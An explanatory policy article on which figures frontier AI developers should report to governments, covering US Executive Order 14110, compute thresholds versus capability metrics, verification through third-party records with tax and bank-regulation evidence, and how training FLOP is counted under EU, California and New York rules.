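# What AI developers should report for external oversight: observable inputs or internal metrics

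## What developers are asked to report, and to whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Governments and the public depend on these companies for most of what they know about the models, including how much computing went into them, what they can do, how they performed in safety tests, and what has gone wrong with them since. A reporting duty is a legal rule that requires a developer to disclose some of this information, either to an authority or to the public. Whoever drafts the rule has to choose which quantities developers must report. One option is the number of chips a company has bought, which the seller also has on record. Another is a model's score on a test of hacking skill, which is often recorded only by the company that ran the test.

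### An early example from the United States

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed the Commerce Department to collect information from AI developers. The order is no longer in force, but it is a useful example because a single reporting requirement covered training runs, computing clusters and safety tests.

Companies developing or planning to develop large models had to report their current and planned training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and how they protected them. They also had to report who possessed the model's weights, the numbers that make up a finished model and that a thief could copy, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to show dangerous or faulty behaviour. Under a separate clause, anyone with a large computing cluster, whether or not they developed AI, had to report its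 existence, location and computing power.

Until then, only the companies knew the specifics of their frontier training runs, and government officials typically heard of a new model when its maker announced it (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

The Commerce Department took its authority from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from companies to assess the industries behind national defence. On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models (Federal Register, 2024). Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety data, according to Stanford Emerging Technology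 Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*.

The safety data were the weak part of the reporting because two developers could test for the same risks, report honestly, and still submit results that nobody could compare. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the companies had committed to categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. In the meantime, the order listed topics to test: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

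Critics had a different worry, that reporting would turn into licensing. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that the Republican representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers said the order "moves us into a permission based approval process", while Saif Khan, a Commerce official, denied that the department saw it as an approval process. Khan was right about the text, since nothing in the reporting section let the department block a model's release. But Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release and that companies "need to meet that bar", which sounds more like a condition for release than a reporting requirement.

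In September 2024 the Bureau proposed to turn the one-off survey into quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that this immediately halted the requirements for developers. The Bureau had not issued a final rule by then, as Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war* notes, so the quarterly reports had not started. Outsiders cannot judge what the January survey collected, because the Act forbids the department to publish the answers unless the President finds that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. The Bureau's notice mentions "companies that completed the survey" but does not name them or give their number.

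Tam writes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the administration has since largely favoured voluntary safeguards at the federal level, while several states have passed binding laws.

### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, which engineers connect into a cluster inside a data centre that draws a great deal of power. A few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, own their computing hardware. Sastry and colleagues write that most developers rent it from a cloud provider. In both cases the developer pays outside firms for chips, electricity or machine time, and those firms keep their own records.

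Pre-training comes next. The developer feeds the model a very large amount of text and other data, the model predicts what follows, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction a little better. This computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic on two numbers. The total for a whole run, such as 10^26 FLOP, depends mainly on the size of the model, the amount of data and how many times the developer goes through the data.

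Pre-training produces a model that is capable but hard to control, which the developer then improves in post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the scores. In early 2024, post-training typically took much less computing than pre-training, according to Sastry and colleagues. A reporting rule has to specify whether post-training computing counts towards the total. New York's new law includes it, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

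Around this point, the developer tests the model for quality and dangerous abilities. Its staff may also use the model internally to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Internal use can start well before release and can continue without one, so an authority that waits for a release will miss it.

After release, a model serves customers. Running a trained model is called inference. One answer takes almost no computing compared with a training run, but there are so many answers that Sastry and colleagues estimate inference already made up the majority of all AI computing in 2024. A company therefore uses its chips for several kinds of work, and the number of chips does not show how much computing goes to each.

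### Observable inputs, logged inputs and internal metrics

Each of these stages yields numbers, and they differ in who else could know them.

| Stage | A figure the developer could report | Kind of quantity | Who else may hold a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring computing capacity | Chips bought, power drawn, payments to suppliers | Observable input | Chip sellers, utilities, cloud providers |
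| Pre-training and post-training | FLOP of one run | Logged input | A cloud provider may know the chip-hours, not the purpose |
| Testing | Capability scores, red-team results | Internal metric | Outside testers, if the developer let any in |
| Internal use | Chip-hours spent on research | Logged input | Normally nobody |
| Internal use | Share of research work done by AI | Internal metric | Normally nobody |
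| Serving customers | Safety incidents found by monitoring | Internal metric | Sometimes the people harmed |

An observable input is a resource that leaves records or traces outside the developer's control. Chips are the standard example, because they are physical objects and few companies make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts TSMC's share of production of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. An input counts as observable even if only a regulator with the power to demand a supplier's sales records can find the figure.

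People who argue about reporting commonly contrast "inputs" like these with "internal metrics" such as test scores. Some figures fall between the two. These are logged inputs, resource figures that only the developer's own systems record. For example, the FLOP used in a training run is in a sense a physical quantity, but an outsider can't determine it by observing the building.

An inspector who counts a company's chips and reads its electricity meter learns the most computing the company could have done, which is useful, but not what the company used it for. The 2023 order, for example, covered clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second and training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster of exactly that size would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real clusters run well below the maximum and would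 take longer. In a year at the maximum rate, it could complete about thirty runs of that size, or three hundred runs a tenth as large, none of which would be reportable. It could also do no training and only answer customers' queries.

Authorities can still check logged inputs, but almost only from inside the company. The UN board, a group of scientists who advise the UN, lists the division of computing between training and inference among the things that outsiders can verify now or could verify soon. Its methods all depend on access through auditors, software logs that are hard to falsify, measuring devices on the hardware, or employees with legal protection to speak. The board concedes that even tamper-detecting power meters cannot show what a chip is computing. The Defense Production Act authorises inspection of a company's books, records and premises.

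An internal metric is a figure about capability, safety or research practice that the developer produces through its own tests, ratings or monitoring. Giving an auditor access may not be enough to verify what such a figure implies. The auditor can confirm that the company ran a test and copied down the score correctly, but the score can still mislead if the test was too easy or the testers gave up early. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly "even by their own developers". Yet internal metrics are the figures closest to what overseers worry about, such as whether a model might help somebody build a weapon. Records of inputs, such as a supplier's invoices for a data centre, don't show this.

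### Who must report, and what goes in the report

A quantity can serve as a threshold above which a reporting duty applies to a company, or it can be part of the duty's content, the information the company then has to supply. Drafters and critics often misunderstand each other because one is thinking of the threshold and the other of the content.

The Bureau's 2024 proposed rule separated the trigger for reporting from the content of the report. Each quarter, a company would have to email the Bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large enough computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The Bureau would reply with questions about the training, the protection of the weights, the red-team results and other matters of safety or national security, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The Bureau estimated that between zero and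 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. A company that had sent a notice and then had nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

Training compute is useful as a threshold for rules that cover planned activity because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, whereas a capability score requires a model to test. But compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, as Sastry and colleagues say, and better algorithms keep weakening the connection. Thresholds can also be partly financial. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require test results, safety plans and incident reports from companies that train very large models and also exceed a threshold for AI revenue or research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

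A weakness of the American design was that its threshold for models relied on each developer to identify itself, because the FLOP of a run is a logged input. The duty to report clusters could partly make up for this. An authority that knows who has the large clusters also knows who could have carried out a reportable run, and it can question any of those companies that have reported no runs.

### Public statements and confidential filings

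Developers can report the same figure publicly or to a single office. The Bureau called the information it sought "extremely sensitive" and promised confidentiality. That protects trade secrets and makes it easier for the company to be candid. It also means that only the recipient can notice a mistake, whereas rival companies, academics and former employees can all challenge a published claim. Confidential information may also leak, since a government office that gathers such files in one place becomes a target for spies, as Sastry and colleagues warn.

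*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending different kinds of information to different recipients. Details of training runs, including architecture, data and compute, would go only to government. Risk assessments, incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would go to government, independent experts and other developers that submit reports themselves. The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap, because a technique that makes a model safer may also be part of what makes it perform well. New York's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

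Recipients also differ in how they can use the information reported to them. A regulator can ask follow-up questions if it has staff who understand the answers. Kolt and colleagues write that a government recipient needs technical competence, secure storage, legal authority and independence, and they expect governments to take time to acquire them. California sends reports of critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, which, as an emergency agency, needs speed more than precision. Auditors rely on access to the company rather than on a form, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam. Investors in listed companies already receive audited figures for capital spending, but these rarely separate the chips for one model from a large technology company's other purchases. The public receives whatever the developer puts on its website and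 has to judge how far to believe it.

In 2024 the Commerce Department could have checked the reported clusters against the records of chip sellers and cloud providers. Checking the training runs would have required access inside the companies, and checking the safety results would have required examining the tests and probably rerunning some. Some figures are still harder to check than others, so anyone drafting a reporting duty now has to consider what the recipient will be able to check when deciding which figures to ask for.

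## How to judge whether a quantity is worth reporting

A drafter has to decide what a figure is for before asking how good it is, because a figure that is easy to check can still be useless to the office that receives it. A chip count, for example, is very helpful to a regulator who wants a list of companies to question, but little help in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### Four purposes

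The most modest purpose of reporting is to identify which companies need scrutiny. The authority wants a short list, early and cheaply, and can tolerate some error because it will examine the listed companies more closely afterwards. Lawmakers have usually chosen training compute for this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute thresholds as a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to pre-select models, which then face capability evaluations, reporting duties and incident monitoring. However, a fixed threshold does not keep the list short. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 165 above 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

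To track the pace of development, an overseer needs a series of figures that the developer measures the same way each time. Consistency matters more than accuracy. A company that always leaves out a fifth of its chips will still show the right growth rate, while one that changes its counting method will show a false jump even if both counts are honest. Compute suits this purpose fairly well. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that the computing used to train frontier AI has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Test scores make a worse series, because developers move to a harder test once their models get nearly everything right. But growth in compute only shows growth in effort. An overseer who worries that AI is speeding up its own development will also want to know how much of the research AI is doing, which normally only the developer knows.

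An authority deciding whether a model is safe enough needs results about the model itself, such as what it can do for a malicious user and how well its safeguards hold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines regulators eventually authorising releases based on independent tests, and demanding more tests or safeguards where the results fall short. Resource figures cannot replace those results. Small errors in the results also matter, at least when the model is close to the threshold for being safe enough.

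The hardest case is an agreement to slow AI development, because its parties may be rivals who expect each other to cheat. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption and their location among the things such parties might verify. The parties need these figures if the agreement limits chips, but if it limits training runs, they also need to know what the chips are being used for. Experts disagree widely about whether verification devices built into the hardware could establish this between states. The board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Negotiators might therefore do better to limit something they can count, even if they would rather limit something else.

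### Five tests

Five tests help to compare the candidates: validity, verifiability, timeliness, resistance to gaming and commercial sensitivity. The purpose decides how much each one matters.

Validity is how well a figure tracks what the overseer cares about. A score on difficult virology questions has some validity as a sign of biological risk. A chip count has very little, though it is a valid sign of who could train a large model.

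Verifiability is how closely an outsider can check whether a reported figure is true, and how much effort and money that takes. It applies only to the figure itself, so a verified score can still come from a bad test.

A figure is timely if it arrives while the recipient can still act on it. Developers can't measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it, and by then, as Belfield points out, somebody may be able to steal the model. Chip orders and building permits come much earlier, often before the developer has decided what to train. Incident reports come last, after something has gone wrong.

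A figure resists gaming if a developer can't improve it without improving the thing it stands for. A developer can game a figure without lying. A company that must report training runs above 10^26 FLOP can stop a run at 9.9 × 10^25 and truthfully say it has nothing to report. It can also train a model on questions that resemble a safety test and then report the score accurately. Verification doesn't help in either case, because both reports are true.

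Commercial sensitivity is what the company, or its country, could lose if the figure gets out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls the problem the "transparency-security tradeoff" and considers it worst where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. Sensitivity depends heavily on the level of detail. Competitors could already estimate a company's yearly total of chips from the size of its buildings, but a monthly breakdown by project would reveal its priorities.

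Few figures do well on all five criteria. The figures that best indicate danger tend to be the hardest to verify, and this causes most of the disagreement over inputs and internal metrics.

### Who else has a record

An outsider can check a figure by repeating the measurement or by comparing the figure with a record held by someone other than the developer. Comparison usually takes less work and does not require the developer's cooperation. The drafter should ask who holds such a record, and how wrong the figure could be without the comparison showing it.

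Suppose a developer owns 500,000 AI chips. Outsiders who have studied sales records and power supplies also arrive at 500,000, give or take 20%, so they cannot rule out any number between 400,000 and 600,000. The developer could report 400,000 chips, leave out 100,000 and contradict nobody. If it reported 300,000, the figure would fall outside the range and somebody would ask questions. (The limit is looser when the outside estimate is itself too low. A company that really had 600,000 chips could also report 400,000, and would then be hiding 200,000.)

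A count with a 20% margin of error could miss 100,000 of a company's 500,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, the missing chips together reach 10^20 operations a second, the threshold at which the 2023 US executive order made a cluster reportable. Running at 40% of that peak, they could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. A 20% margin is therefore far too wide for an agreement that forbids secret training runs of that size, though it is accurate enough for listing companies to examine, since a company with 400,000 chips would be on any such list.

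Additional records can narrow the margin if they are independent. A company that leaves 100,000 chips out of its report also has to account for the electricity they draw and the money it paid for them. But estimates from two analysts who start from the same leaked sales figure should count as one estimate.

Suppose a company tests how well an unreleased model finds flaws in software, gets a capability score of 70%, and reports 30%. There are no supplier records or meter readings to check the score against, so the company could report any figure from zero to 100%. Employees may know the true score, but an authority can't count on one of them to come forward. After release, outsiders can run the test themselves, although usually on a version with safeguards that refuse some of the questions. Before release, or if the company only ever uses the model internally, there is no independent score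 unless the developer lets outside testers in. Their result would limit how far the developer's own figure could stray from the true one, provided the testers don't depend on the developer's goodwill for their next contract.

### The argument for inputs

The best-known argument for starting with inputs comes from Sastry and colleagues, who identify four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to an AI model. Compute is detectable because the data centres that train frontier models are large and conspicuous. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. It is quantifiable because people can count chips and look up their specifications. Finally, few companies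 supply it. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and ASML is the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients, and the finished model, on the same properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
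| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the paper's judgements, not measurements, but the contrast between the first and last columns is hard to dispute. The trained model is what might do harm, and outsiders can neither easily find it nor quantify it.

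The properties help a reporting duty in different ways. Detectability and a short list of suppliers mean that records exist besides the developer's own. Quantifiability means that buyer and seller will record the same number. Excludability gives the authority something to withhold from a company that refuses to report, though it does not make reports more accurate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme that combines these properties. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing would check the notification before granting access. A developer that rented its computing could not train the model without notifying. The board compares this with airlines verifying passenger lists and banks verifying customers' identities.

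The argument is weaker for the FLOP of a training run than for chips. Sastry and colleagues say in a footnote that measuring hardware is separate from measuring a model by its training compute, and that methods for measuring training compute are not yet fully standardised. Legal thresholds mostly use training compute, which is a logged input, so the advantages of chips don't automatically carry over to them. Sastry and colleagues also grant that somebody could hide the hardware by putting a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, though nobody has shown this for an AI supercomputer.

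The argument for starting with inputs is still good, because an authority that does so deals with a small number of companies, hears from them early, and has some idea of how wrong its figures could be. But the value of those figures depends on AI continuing to improve mainly through more compute, which Belfield states as an assumption. He writes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if that stopped being true or if algorithms became much more efficient.

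### The argument against

Sara Hooker criticized that assumption in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes both passages with approval. A model below a threshold can still match one above it, for instance because it learned from a larger model or gets more computing time for each answer. A threshold could also count the computing used for answers, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that it would then depend on how people use the model, which a developer may not know when it has to report.

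The objection applies to more than thresholds. Limiting the error in a chip count does not limit the error in an estimate of danger. Officials who have one reliable number may also use it for decisions it can't support because the other numbers are less reliable. An uncertain measurement of the right thing can be more useful than a precise measurement of something else, and it nearly always is when deciding whether to release a model.

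Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls the thresholds "one tool among many" and the debate over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided", because the two supplement each other. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* cites Hooker on the thresholds' imprecision but still supports using them. The two sides partly have different uses of compute in mind. Hooker objects to it as a measure of risk, while the defenders mostly want to use it to decide which models to assess for risk.

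That reply covers only the harmless models that a compute filter catches, which the later evaluation will clear after some extra paperwork. If the filter misses a dangerous model, no evaluation follows and nothing later in the process corrects the mistake. If Hooker is right, we should expect such misses. A drafter can prevent some of them by applying the threshold to a company's total chips or spending, so that a large developer has to report its small models too. A small company with a small but dangerous model would still not have to report it. Sastry and colleagues accept that governing compute won't deal with such cases and give specialised military AI as an example.

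### What taxpayers report when somebody else reports it too

In AI, arguments about second records rest mostly on reasoning, but other fields have tested them. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*. Auditors thoroughly examined a randomly chosen half of the returns and left the other half unaudited. The following year, randomly chosen people from both halves received letters threatening an audit.

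The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. An earlier draft of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put the evasion rates at 0.3% and 37% respectively, and said that third parties reported 95% of all income. The letters and the earlier audits changed how much self-reported income people declared but had no effect on income that third parties reported, presumably because there was hardly any evasion to deter.

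The experiment randomized audits and letters but not kinds of income. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, which could partly explain the gap between 0.3% and 37%. The gap probably also understates the cheating, since auditors can miss income that nobody else has on record. The experiment is still among the best evidence available on honest reporting.

The comparison carries over reasonably well to chips if officials receive suppliers' sales figures, as the Danish tax authority receives figures from third parties. A sales ledger that stayed in a supplier's office would deter much less misreporting, so a duty on developers to report their chips should come with a duty on suppliers to report their sales. The two reports would also match less exactly than they do for wages. An employer and employee record the same payment under the same definition, while a chip seller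 knows what it shipped but not what is running a year later. The buyer may have resold some chips or left them in storage, and it may be renting others abroad. An employer also has little reason to help one employee cheat, but a supplier might well want to please a customer that buys 100,000 chips at a time.

Capability scores are like self-reported income in that there is no second record to check them against, so the Danish result is a reason not to take them on trust. The letters suggest that a credible prospect of an audit improves even figures like these, at least where a false figure carries a penalty. But unlike a taxpayer, who generally knows what he earned, a developer may honestly not know what its model can do, and the threat of an audit won't change that.

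### What banks report when the figure costs them money

A study of German banks is closer to the problem of internal metrics because it concerns an estimate that the banks produced with their own models. Banks have to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, known as capital, to absorb losses. Under the older international rules, an ordinary company loan of €100 required €8 of capital however risky the company was. This gave banks a reason to favour riskier borrowers, who paid more interest on loans that required the same capital. A reform that took effect in 2007, Basel II, let banks estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. This made capital requirements somewhat harder to verify, but was meant to make them a more valid measure of risk.

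In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used the German central bank's register of large loans to study what happened when banks could use their own models to set capital requirements. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, the 45 that applied to do so were the largest and made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over several years. For a while, then, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others for which it reported an estimate that had no effect on capital. Many companies also borrowed from more than one of these banks. The researchers could therefore compare two estimates of the chance that the same company would default within the year, one that affected a bank's capital requirement and one that did not.

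Where it did, the estimated probability was 22 to 29% lower, which cut the required capital for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5%. The researchers also compared the estimates with the defaults that later occurred. If the formula had used the actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans.

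The bias was larger at banks that were short of capital, which had more to gain from it. It came mostly from new loans. Estimates for existing borrowers hardly moved when the rules changed, and a change there would have been easy for a supervisor to spot. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had rated as safer, which suggests that someone at these banks knew the loans were riskier than their ratings implied. Behn and colleagues, who published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, do not allege fraud. They can't rule out that the bank whose model is most optimistic about a company tends to win its business, which would produce low estimates without anyone deliberately lowering them. But they think the interest rates suggest this isn't the full explanation.

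This happened even though the banks were supervised. A bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before a supervisor would approve it, and had to validate it every year after that. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors examined them one at a time without seeing the interest rates.

A footnote in the 2021 version reports that underreporting was weaker for the roughly 0.1% of companies that had a credit rating from an outside agency. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were reluctant to underreport when the supervisor had a second record, the public rating, to compare with their estimate. This is weak evidence because the group is tiny and the footnote doesn't give the figures behind the result.

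The study is relevant to AI because a developer that judges whether its own model has reached a danger level is in much the same position as a bank that rates its own borrowers. Both use a complicated method that leaves room for judgement, and both have a stake in the answer. However, the study compared the banks' ratings with later defaults, using well over 200,000 observations of loans under the banks' own models. Judgements that an AI model could not help to build a weapon have no comparable record of outcomes, so a similar bias in AI could last much longer before anyone noticed.

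The other, more reassuring difference is that every estimate under Basel II affected how much capital a bank had to hold. The same banks' figures did not show the same downward bias when no capital depended on them. A developer that only has to disclose a score is under less pressure than one whose score decides whether it may release a model, although its reputation still depends on the result. This is awkward for the drafter, because a figure is most likely to be honest when it has no consequences, but an authority has little use for such a figure.

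### A crude figure beside a refined one

Bank regulators dealt with this by adding a second, cruder figure. *Basel III leverage ratio framework*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, explains that many banks had borrowed excessively before the financial crisis while their risk-based ratios looked strong. The Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, therefore introduced a leverage ratio that compares a bank's capital with its total exposures and ignores how risky they are. Reynolds (2014), in *Basel III Framework*, gives the minimum as 3%. A bank with €100 billion of exposures needs at least €3 billion of capital, regardless of the risk its models estimate.

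The Basel Committee kept the models. Its *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* (2014) called the ratio "critical and complementary" to the risk-based rules, and its current standard, *LEV20 Calculation*, still describes the ratio as a backstop. According to Behn and colleagues, the committee later agreed on another safeguard, an "output floor" that limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement below the standard one.

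Bankers raised the same objection that Hooker would later raise about compute. The law firm Davis Polk, quoted in the finance magazine CFO, called a leverage ratio "too blunt an instrument for prudential financial regulation" because two banks with very different risks could hold the same capital. The objection is correct, but it matters less if the ratio sets the capital requirement only when the models produce an implausibly low one.

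An AI law could copy this arrangement. Capability evaluations would determine most of a developer's duties, and its compute would set the minimum. A developer with very large training runs and reassuring test results could earn lighter duties, but would still have to report incidents and give outside testers access. The comparison with banks is imperfect, because capital directly absorbs a bank's losses, while compute is only indirectly connected with harm. Nobody has an equivalent of the 3% minimum for AI either.

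The banks' experience also shows that such a minimum can become the main rule. *Whose leverage ratio is it anyway?* cites a Basel Committee study in which the leverage ratio was the tightest requirement at 59% of European banks and 25% of banks in the Americas. Such a bank once again has an incentive to make riskier loans, since they need no more capital than safe ones. A developer whose duties depended mainly on compute would likewise have a reason to get more capability out of each chip. Developers already do this to save money, so the minimum would need regular revision even if nobody tried to game it.

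## Counting the compute used to train a model

Laws with a compute threshold use a crude measure, the total FLOP used to train a model. The developer calculates it from either the size of the model and the amount of data or the number of chips and how long they ran. Both calculations are simple. Deciding which work to include is harder, and that decision can change the total by more than the usual measurement errors.

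### Counting from the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model multiplies every parameter it uses (parameters are the individual numbers in its weights) by an input and adds up the results. This forward pass takes about two operations per parameter. During training, an algorithm then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The training compute C is therefore roughly

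C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. If the developer goes through the same data several times, D includes every repetition.

Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N must be the number of active parameters. If the invented model had a trillion parameters in total but used only 200 billion for each token, the answer would still be 4.8 × 10^25. Using the full trillion in the formula would give 2.4 × 10^26, which is five times too high.

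The formula also leaves out some of the extra work that long texts require. Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla (2025) examined how much this matters in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Most of that model's training examples were about 8,000 tokens long, and the gap would be wider for a model trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

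### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the machines:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second under ideal conditions. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models use 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and other calculations finish.

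Suppose the developer of the invented model used 50,000 H100s for 28 days, or about 2.42 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. The total is 50,000 × (2.42 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4, which again comes to about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Utilisation is the weak point of this estimate. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60%, so an outsider who knew the exact number of chips and the dates, but not the utilisation, could only place the run between 2.4 × 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. In one of its own examples, the Commission had to assume a utilisation of 50% to convert the 370,000 chip-hours that the developer of a small language model had published into FLOP.

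Chips also work faster with less precise numbers, which complicates the count. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so anyone who applies the 16-bit peak speed to an 8-bit run will report about half the correct total.

### Using one count to check the other

Erben and colleagues found that the two counts differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across the 23 models for which both were available. They recommend that developers report both counts and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the counts were 4.8 × 10^25 and 6.7 × 10^25, the official figure would be 5.7 × 10^25. A much larger gap would be a reason to ask whether the developer had left something out.

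This check depends on the accuracy of the utilisation figure. Developers usually measure utilisation by comparing the tokens a cluster processes each second with the most it could process, given the model's design. That maximum depends on the number of operations needed per token, which comes from the first formula. A hardware count that uses this kind of utilisation will therefore almost automatically match the model count, even if the developer has misstated the model's size. A regulator who wants two independent figures should ask for utilisation from the chips' own logs. Small differences are to be expected, because the logs will include some work that the model count leaves out, such as repeating a calculation to save memory.

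*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a new family of models, gives an example of a hardware count. The developers followed the Commission's formula and listed separate blocks of chips for separate jobs. For the large model, they used the utilisation they had measured on the small one. That may be reasonable, but a reader who saw only the total would not know they had done it.

The Commission lets developers choose any method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and expects them to document their assumptions. An estimate within this margin can still put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

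No outside party routinely checks developers' compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that every jurisdiction it examined relied on figures from developers and had no independent technical way to confirm them or to find undisclosed training runs. Cloud providers could confirm chips and dates for the companies that rent from them. The model count is harder to confirm because it requires the number of parameters and tokens, which developers often treat as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware count for regulation, partly for this reason. But if a law counts some activities and exempts others, only the developer can sort the chip-hours into the right categories.

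### What belongs in the total

Pre-training accounts for only part of the compute. Suppose the developer of the invented model also used 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose too that it used a larger model, with a trillion active parameters, to write 12.5 trillion tokens of synthetic training data, and kept the best tenth. Writing requires only the forward pass, so this took 2 × 10^12 × (12.5 × 10^12), or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding both to the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP used for pre-training brings the total to 1.03 × 10^26, just above the threshold in the American state laws.

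The Commission's general rule is that developers should count any compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For private synthetic data, this would include the compute used to generate samples the developer discarded. If developers could count only the compute for the tenth of the samples they kept, the hypothetical model's total would be about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers can exclude other work from the European total, including tests, red-teaming, and research that helps the model only through what people learn from it. They can also exclude publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell from other public text. More importantly, they can exclude the training of teacher models and reward models. In distillation, a teacher is a model (usually a larger one) whose outputs another model learns to imitate. A reward model scores another model's answers during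 reinforcement learning. The guidelines exempt training these models but not running them. The developers of *Thomson* counted the 32 chips that ran their scoring model throughout each stage of reinforcement learning.

California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That list omits synthetic data, teacher models and reward models. If a court read it narrowly, the invented model's compute would count as 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would not be a frontier model in California. In the EU, pre-training alone would have put the model over the threshold, which is ten times lower.

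New York's RAISE Act originally covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model, but the legislature removed this provision when it brought the law closer to California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The legislature also removed a requirement that a frontier model's compute cost more than $100 million.

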